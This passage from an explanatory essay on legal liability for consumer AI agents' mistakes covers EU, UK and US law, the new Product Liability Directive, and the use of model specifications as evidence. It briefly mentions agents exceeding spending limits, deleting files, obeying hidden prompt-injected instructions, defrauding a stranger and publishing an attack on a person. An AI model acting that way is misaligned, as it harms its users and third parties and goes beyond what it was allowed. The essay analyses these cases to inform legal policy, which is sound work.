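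These figures assume the shop refuses to take the phone back. In the EU it generally can't refuse within the 14 days, so the user would lose little more than the postage.

### Will a court enforce the clause against the user?

If the shop and the bank both refuse, the user can turn to the AI company, which will cite its terms. The result depends heavily on where the user lives.

#### The EU and the UK

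Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term in a consumer contract doesn't bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses almost the same test. The EU directive also lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the business performs badly.

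A clause making users responsible for everything an agent does is open to this objection when it covers mistakes that only the company could have prevented. The company could reply that the clause is reasonable because the user chooses the agent's task and what it can access. It might also argue that the clause describes the main subject of the contract, since courts can't review such terms for fairness if they are in plain language. That argument seems weak because people subscribe to get an assistant, not to take on its errors.

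In the EU and UK, courts must also read an ambiguous consumer term in the way most favorable to the consumer. The words "on your behalf" are ambiguous, so a consumer there has a good argument that they do not cover the $600 phone.

The consumer also has rights that the terms can't remove. Under a 2019 EU directive, digital services must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A company can depart from that standard only if it tells the consumer specifically what is missing and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it. A general warning that actions may not "operate as you intended" probably doesn't meet that condition. But the remedy is a repaired service, a lower price or an end to the contract. A refund of part of a $20 subscription would cover little of a $600 loss. The directive leaves claims for further damages to national law.

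UK consumers have similar rights for paid digital content. A company that supplies a service to consumers must also use reasonable care and skill, and its contract can't exclude that duty. The contract can limit compensation for a breach, but the limit must be fair and no lower than the price the consumer paid. Dots probably involve both digital content and a service, and it isn't clear which rules a court would apply to a given failure.

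Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss in its UK terms but not in its US terms, which shows how much the law shapes the terms. In an archived UK version, Anthropic defines a loss as foreseeable if it was an obvious consequence of its breach, or if both sides had it in mind when they made the agreement. Anthropic also confirms there that the terms do not affect the consumer's statutory rights.

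This definition could work against Anthropic. The company warns in its later terms that Actions may contain errors, so it would have difficulty claiming that nobody foresaw a wrong purchase. Even if the loss was foreseeable, the user would still have to show that Anthropic broke the agreement or was negligent. The archived UK terms ban business use and exclude lost profits, so a self-employed user who lost a client would have a weaker claim than the phone buyer.

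A regulator can sometimes act so that consumers don't have to bring the case themselves, which matters when each user has lost only a few hundred pounds. Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

#### The United States

American consumers have no general unfair-terms statute of this kind. They mostly rely on unconscionability, a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms. California courts, which matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, normally look for both an unfair process, such as a hidden term or a contract the customer had no chance to negotiate, and an unreasonably one-sided result. The more unfair one of these is, the less unfair the other has to be.

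A user can easily show that the terms weren't negotiated, but that is true of almost every consumer contract. OpenAI's position is stronger because its terms are public and users can opt out of arbitration. The user's best evidence of a one-sided result is probably the gap between the loss and the liability cap, together with the company's control over the model. Anthropic's requirement that US consumers indemnify it without limit looks more vulnerable than either company's cap, because consumers rarely expect to insure a technology company against lawsuits.

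Proskauer notes that courts sometimes find online terms too well hidden to bind anyone and sometimes find a particular clause unconscionable. It looks difficult for users to argue that these terms were hidden, because the companies ask them to accept the terms when opening an account.

California also doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud, for deliberately injuring someone or, generally, for gross negligence. In 2025 the California Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers clauses that cap damages for deliberate harm as well as clauses that exclude them. An ordinary wrong purchase by an agent doesn't fall under this rule, but a company would be in a much worse position if it released an update knowing that it made agents ignore spending limits.

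A user who defeats the clause still needs a legal claim. The phone buyer could try negligence, but American courts generally don't allow negligence claims between parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial. A user whose files were deleted might more easily claim property damage, although courts disagree about whether lost data counts. A claim for misleading advertising could avoid the limit on negligence claims if the company had promised that its agent always asks before buying.

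The liability cap may not matter to a user who has a claim. If the user can resell the unopened phone for $500, the loss is $100, which is within either company's cap.

No court in the United States, the EU or the UK seems to have decided whether a clause making consumers answer for an AI agent's mistakes is enforceable. The clauses are new and most losses are small. OpenAI's American consumers also usually have to take disputes to private arbitration, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts. The first useful ruling may well come from Europe, where a consumer group or regulator can challenge a term without waiting for a customer with a large loss.

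### What changes under the EU Product Liability Directive?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud software. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt from the new directive.

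The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor would recognize
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

The directive does not cover financial loss alone, so it does not apply to the $600 phone, the surplus ink cartridges or the wrongly booked cottage, where nothing was damaged. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the directive covers the cost of recovering them because the files were personal data. It also covers property damage, such as when an agent turns off the heating in an empty house in January and the pipes burst.

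The directive does not cover data that someone uses even partly for work, so William Baude's lecture notes and PocketOS's booking database would not qualify. It excludes physical property, such as a laptop, only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. There may also be no loss to compensate if the victim can restore the data from a backup free of charge.

A contract can't exclude or limit this liability. If the photographs cost €2,000 to recover, the manufacturer can't rely on a clause making the user responsible for "all Actions" or on a cap of a few hundred dollars. The rule is meant to make manufacturers pay for the dangers of their products, and without it they could avoid paying by changing their terms. A court can still reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault. The company might argue, for example, that the user ignored a warning or kept no backup.

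The victim has to show that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. A judge must consider its foreseeable use, how it was presented to the public and whether it can go on learning after release. One deleted folder doesn't by itself prove a defect, since even a good product can fail. But a user could cite a published model specification. If a company has told the public that its agent takes care to avoid irreversible harm, people might be entitled to expect that it does. That would give the specification a legal use that the user terms exclude, but no court has considered the argument.

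It would be very difficult for a consumer to prove a claim against an AI company without the directive's rules on evidence. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the victim has a plausible case. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Logs of the agent's actions would probably be the most important evidence.

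Companies may have a defense if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defense. It would be an awkward argument for companies that already admit their agents make mistakes. A manufacturer also usually cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after release, if the defect came from an update or from software still under the manufacturer's control.

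The first disputes could be over when the new directive starts to apply. Dots went on sale before 9 December 2026, so OpenAI could argue that the old directive still governs them. Users could reply that a large enough update makes the software a new product, and companies replace the models behind their agents every few months. The UK isn't bound by the new directive, and its product liability law dates from 1987, so a British user with the same deleted photographs would have to rely mainly on the Consumer Rights Act and Anthropic's promise about foreseeable loss.

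## How else could responsibility be divided?

Most losses from an agent's mistakes stay with the user, except for damage that the EU's new product rules cover. There are reasonable arguments both for this arrangement and for moving more of the loss to the AI company.

### The case for each side

The user chooses the task, decides which accounts the agent can reach and benefits when the task goes well. Only the user knows, for example, that a holiday cottage has to be free in the first week of June, or that losing a particular folder would be a disaster. Users can also watch their own bank accounts. If the AI company paid for every mistake, it would probably raise its prices, and people who use agents to order ink would help pay for mistakes made by agents that manage client databases.

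Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that software developers have long been hard to sue, and that exposing them to ordinary injury claims could bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

The AI company trains the model and can learn from the mistakes agents make for all its users. When an agent orders forty cartridges, the user sees one odd event, but OpenAI may see that hundreds of agents began misreading quantities after the same update, and it can fix the fault for everyone. It can also spread the cost of the remaining mistakes over millions of customers. As long as users bear the losses, the company has less financial reason to prevent them, though it may still lose customers.

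### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between such arguments in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

Suppose agents make a million purchases a month and get one in 10,000 wrong, at an average cost of $400 per mistake. The losses come to $40,000. If users' time was worth $20 an hour, spending 18 seconds checking each purchase would cost them $100,000. If the AI company could prevent the same mistakes with $10,000 of software that compares the basket with the request, the company would bear the loss under the test.

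The result depends on the size of the purchase. Each check costs the user 10 cents. At the same error rate, the expected loss is 4 cents on a $400 purchase, so checking isn't worth the cost, but it is 38 cents on the $3,800 cottage. Under these assumptions, users should check purchases above $1,000 themselves if no software does it for them. The figures are invented, and only the AI company could supply real ones.

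The three kinds of failure below give different results.

The case for leaving the loss with the user is strongest when the instruction was vague, but even then it depends on who could more easily have prevented the mistake. In the desktop example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), where the assistant deletes every file, the user could have written a longer instruction, but probably didn't notice that the short one was ambiguous. The model can ask one question before deleting anything, so the company seems better placed to prevent the loss. If a user asks for "the usual ink" without mentioning that they have bought a new printer, the user is better placed, because only they have that information and no reasonable amount of training would supply it.

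If the user clearly asks for four cartridges and the model orders forty, the user has already taken the easy precaution of giving a clear instruction. The company can improve the model or add a check outside it. But users can limit the damage from some errors. For example, a backup costs a few dollars a month and also protects against theft and broken disks, which is a good argument for splitting the loss when an agent deletes files that had no copy.

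In a prompt injection, the attacker could have prevented the loss by not attacking, though the attacker usually can't be found. The user can't see the hidden text, but their settings mattered in Trajectory Labs' tests, where OpenAI's coding agent resisted attacks better in its safer mode. Anthropic's latest models resisted them better still, even without approvals, which suggests that the company's choices matter more.

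The test therefore favors holding the company responsible for most model errors and prompt injections. For vague instructions, it divides responsibility according to who had the missing information. Applying the test separately to each $400 dispute would be expensive. A fixed rule for each kind of failure would be cheaper, although someone would still have to establish which kind it was.

### Employer-style liability

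Some scholars, including Anat Lior, compare AI agents to employees and would make whoever puts an agent to work pay for the harm it does, just as employers pay for harm their employees do. A business then couldn't avoid liability by replacing a clerk with software. The rule would change little for a consumer with a dot, because the consumer put the agent to work.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the comparison leaves gaps. In his example, a user sends an agent online to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Employers normally aren't liable for what an employee does outside the job, so the stranger would probably have no claim against the user or the developer.

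Making developers liable for their models' carelessness could also lead them to choose less effective precautions. For example, a developer might be able either to train a model to refuse suspicious requests or to check users' identities before giving them a dangerous capability. Liability for the model's behavior gives the developer some reason to choose the training, even if identity checks would work better.

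Ramakrishnan concedes that employer-style liability could fill one gap in American negligence law. If an agent defrauds someone to keep its user's online shop profitable, the victim generally has no negligence claim against the developer, because they have lost only money. He would prefer to fill the gap by extending developers' duty of care to financial harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That would help the fraud victim, but probably not a user whose agent merely booked the wrong week.

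### An objective standard of care

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that people could therefore avoid liability by using AI, which doesn't have intentions in the way humans do. They would judge AI by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would do, and hold the people and companies behind it to those standards, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

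The duty would depend on each party's role. Users would have to take reasonable care in giving instructions and using the results. Companies would have to take reasonable care in design, training and testing, and when they host a program for others. Ayres and Balkin apply their approach mainly to defamation and copyright, but a rule they borrow from product liability matters for agents. Under that rule, a warning doesn't excuse careless design, so Anthropic's warning that Actions may not "operate as you intended" would not settle whether the company had been careful enough.

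The main difficulty is deciding what "reasonable" means for a general-purpose agent. Courts could compare a diagnostic program's error rate with that of doctors, but Ramakrishnan asks what they would compare with a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down, since no human does the same job. He proposes judging the developer's testing, monitoring and release decisions rather than the model's conduct. Ayres and Balkin could accept much of that, since they also want the duties to fall on people.

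### Agency theory and OpenAI's 2023 paper

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the law and economics of human agents to identify what could go wrong with AI agents. An agent may know things its user doesn't, exceed its authority, act against its user's interests or delegate badly. Employers deal with these problems through bonuses, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that they will work well on software that acts very fast, makes decisions people can't interpret and loses nothing when it is punished.

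Kolt would therefore allocate liability according to how well each person or company involved could have prevented the harm, given its information (such as safety test results) and its power to change the agent. Kolt would also consider whether each has the resources to remedy the harm, which Calabresi's test does not. Asking who was to blame would work less well, since each party could point to the agent's autonomy. Kolt also wants agents to have identifiers and activity logs. The logs would show whether a wrong purchase came from a vague instruction or a model error.

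Kolt raises a problem with holding AI agents to the standard of care for human agents. The law expects more of specialists, so an agent built for tax returns would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. Large companies might therefore leave specialized agents to smaller firms that build them less safely. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey, describes a proposed change to agency law that would identify an agent's principal by involvement, supervisory power and direct control. Under that test, the principal could be the AI company as well as the user.

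Before OpenAI sold agents to consumers, it published a 2023 paper by Shavit and colleagues on governing agentic AI systems. According to Kolt, the paper suggested ledgers of agents' actions and identifiers similar to business registrations. It also held that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms arguably meets that condition by making the user accountable. But the principle doesn't specify which person or company should be accountable, and a user often has the least power to prevent the harm and the least money to pay for it. The paper also warned that agents may produce more reasoning than a user can keep up with, which would make it harder for users to carry out the duty of oversight that OpenAI later gave them.

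### Proposals that go beyond ordinary losses

A few scholars have suggested making AI systems legal persons. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think this is unnecessary, because the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without giving the system legal status. They list factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the proposal, those who answer for the conduct could include developers, deployers, integrators and users, which leaves open how to divide a loss among them.

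Shruti Rajagopalan also rejects legal personhood for AI agents. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Some AI agents have no such officeholder, as Scott Shambaugh discovered when an agent published a blog post attacking him. Her concern is enforcement, because even a perfect rule for dividing losses doesn't help a victim who can't find anyone to pay.

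The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organization that campaigns on AI risk, would make the largest developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, even if they had been careful. It would also bar the defense that a model acted "contrary to its design", but it wouldn't cover smaller losses such as a $3,800 booking. Ramakrishnan objects to such strict liability because much of the benefit of a model goes to people other than its developer. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back useful products.

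### Insurance and company guarantees

Insurance can spread losses without settling who was at fault. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling insurance, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, that pays businesses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An airline could use such a policy for its chatbot's mistakes, but the policy isn't designed for someone with a $20 subscription. For consumers, the nearest equivalent is American Express's protection against incorrect purchases by AI, which comes from a card company rather than the agent's maker.

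An AI company could offer a similar guarantee. In the earlier example, refunding every mistaken purchase would cost an average of 4 cents per purchase, or 3.5 cents if users covered the first $50 of each loss. A company with a reliable agent could afford this more easily than competitors with less reliable ones, so customers could treat the guarantee as some evidence of reliability.

The usual objection is that people take less care when someone else pays. Some users might also blame the agent for purchases they simply regret. The company would have the conversation as evidence of what users asked for, and the $50 would give them a reason to be careful. A guarantee is much harder to price for deleted files or leaked emails, where a single loss could be enormous.

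### Could a company's specification be used against it?

These proposals would require new laws, court rulings or products, but published specifications already exist, and plaintiffs have begun to cite one. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards two months before his death. The complaint cites a revision of OpenAI's Model Spec that removed suicide and self-harm from one of its lists.

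TIME reports that guidance from May 2024 told the model not to quit conversations about self-harm and not to encourage or enable it. The family's lawyer calls these rules contradictory. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design, negligence and breach of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI has answered that it took reasonable precautions and tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

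The Raine family uses OpenAI's guidance as evidence that the company made bad choices. A user whose agent overspent would instead argue that the Model Spec set the right rule and the model broke it. There are three ways the buyer of the $600 phone could rely on OpenAI's rule that agents must stay within the agreed scope.

#### As a promise

The wording of the Model Spec makes this difficult. OpenAI writes "we are committed to" and "we further commit" about its own conduct. It promises, for example, that personalization in ChatGPT will not override any principle above guideline level. The rules for agents are instead instructions to the assistant. OpenAI can reply that it has promised only to aim for this behavior.

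The contract also excludes the Model Spec, as an earlier section explained. American courts sometimes enforce a promise outside a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The phone buyer would have to show that they had read the rule and trusted the agent because of it, which few users could. They would also have read, in the same overview, that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", which would make it hard to show that their reliance was reasonable.

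Anthropic's remark that it is "ultimately responsible for Claude" sounds more like a promise, but it doesn't identify anyone Anthropic would owe money to.

#### As evidence of reasonable care

The most promising use of a model specification is to help prove negligence. Lawfare explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. One company's specification isn't an industry standard, but Corporate Compliance Insights expects claimants to cite companies' internal policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. Claimants may also present these policies and statements as a duty the company imposed on itself.

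The Model Spec could help prove that OpenAI foresaw the danger, since it describes agents exceeding their limits, deleting files and obeying hidden instructions. That would undermine any defense that nobody could have predicted the failure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should be skeptical of that defense anyway when an autonomous agent injures someone.

It also describes precautions that OpenAI considered practical, such as recording a maximum cost that the surrounding platform can enforce. If OpenAI recommended this precaution but sold an agent without it, the phone buyer could ask why.

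Neither point proves that OpenAI was careless. A careful company can train and test a model well and still see it fail once in 10,000 purchases. Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that would help claimants prove negligence. When a model "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance", he would let the case go to a jury without further evidence. He does not say that a specification should define those expectations, but a public rule that agents must stay within their limits would be a natural source for them.

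The statement that models fall short protects OpenAI much less here than against a claim based on a promise. It may even hurt the company by showing that it released its agents knowing about the gap. The usual explanation, that training lags behind a new text, is also getting weaker, since the rule on scope was 13 months old by December 2026.

OpenAI's best reply is that its own rules may be stricter than the law requires. If courts treated every internal rule as the legal minimum, companies that set themselves high standards would face more liability than companies that set none. American courts often admit a company's rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard, which seems a sensible compromise. The phone buyer would also still face the limit on negligence claims for purely financial losses. Someone whose files an agent had deleted would have a better chance of using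 this evidence.

#### As a deceptive statement

American consumer law generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A wrong purchase by an agent doesn't make the Model Spec deceptive, because OpenAI says openly that the document is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly".

But OpenAI also calls the document "in many ways" descriptive. The document doesn't mark which rules describe current behavior and which are still targets, so a reader can't tell whether today's agents reliably follow the rule on spending limits. A general warning about imperfect models could still mislead people if the company knew of a particular failure. If OpenAI's tests showed agents exceeding their budgets in one task out of ten, the words "do not yet fully reflect" would give users a very poor idea of the risk.

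A claimant could also argue that the company never pursued its stated aim, for example by showing that it trained the model to keep people talking while claiming to train it for their benefit. Proving this would require internal documents, which a regulator could obtain more easily than a user with a $600 loss.

A company's account of its own methods can also weaken its claim to the legal protection for sites that host other people's posts. OpenAI may invoke that protection in a lawsuit brought by the insurer Nippon Life. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that a company will find it hard to claim to be neutral if it has published a detailed account of how it shapes and filters its model's output. The article is about OpenAI's System Card, a report on a model's safety, but the Model Spec describes the same kind of control.

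#### Would companies publish less?

The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. If judges could use a specification only against the company that published it, those six would have an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published theirs, and a reason not to publish one.

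Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem with testing. A company that investigates its product's risks creates evidence that it knew about them, which can lead to higher damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. He doubts that liability without proof of fault would help, because evidence that a product causes harm would then cost the company that finds it even more. He wants regulation that requires AI developers to investigate their risks.

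The effect on specifications may be smaller. OpenAI also uses the Model Spec to coordinate its staff and design tests, so it would need some version even if it stopped publishing one. A court could order it to hand over a private version. Secrecy would give the greatest legal advantage in small disputes, where nobody spends enough to obtain internal documents. Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to keep their AI policies but make them realistic and show that they follow them.

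Companies worried about lawsuits may be more likely to publish vaguer documents than to publish none. Claimants can prove that an agent broke a spending limit more easily than they can prove it used poor judgment, so companies could move toward general language like that of Anthropic's constitution. Users would then lose the clearest rules they have.

Legislators could require every large AI company to publish a specification and report how often its models break each rule, which would remove much of the advantage of not publishing. They could also reward disclosure. Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbor in copyright law for AI companies that take reasonable steps, such as filtering out copied text, even if some copying still gets through. A similar rule for agents could protect a company that published its failure rates and enforced users' spending limits in software. The user whose agent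 booked the cottage for the wrong week would still lose $3,800 under that rule, unless the company also had to offer a guarantee.
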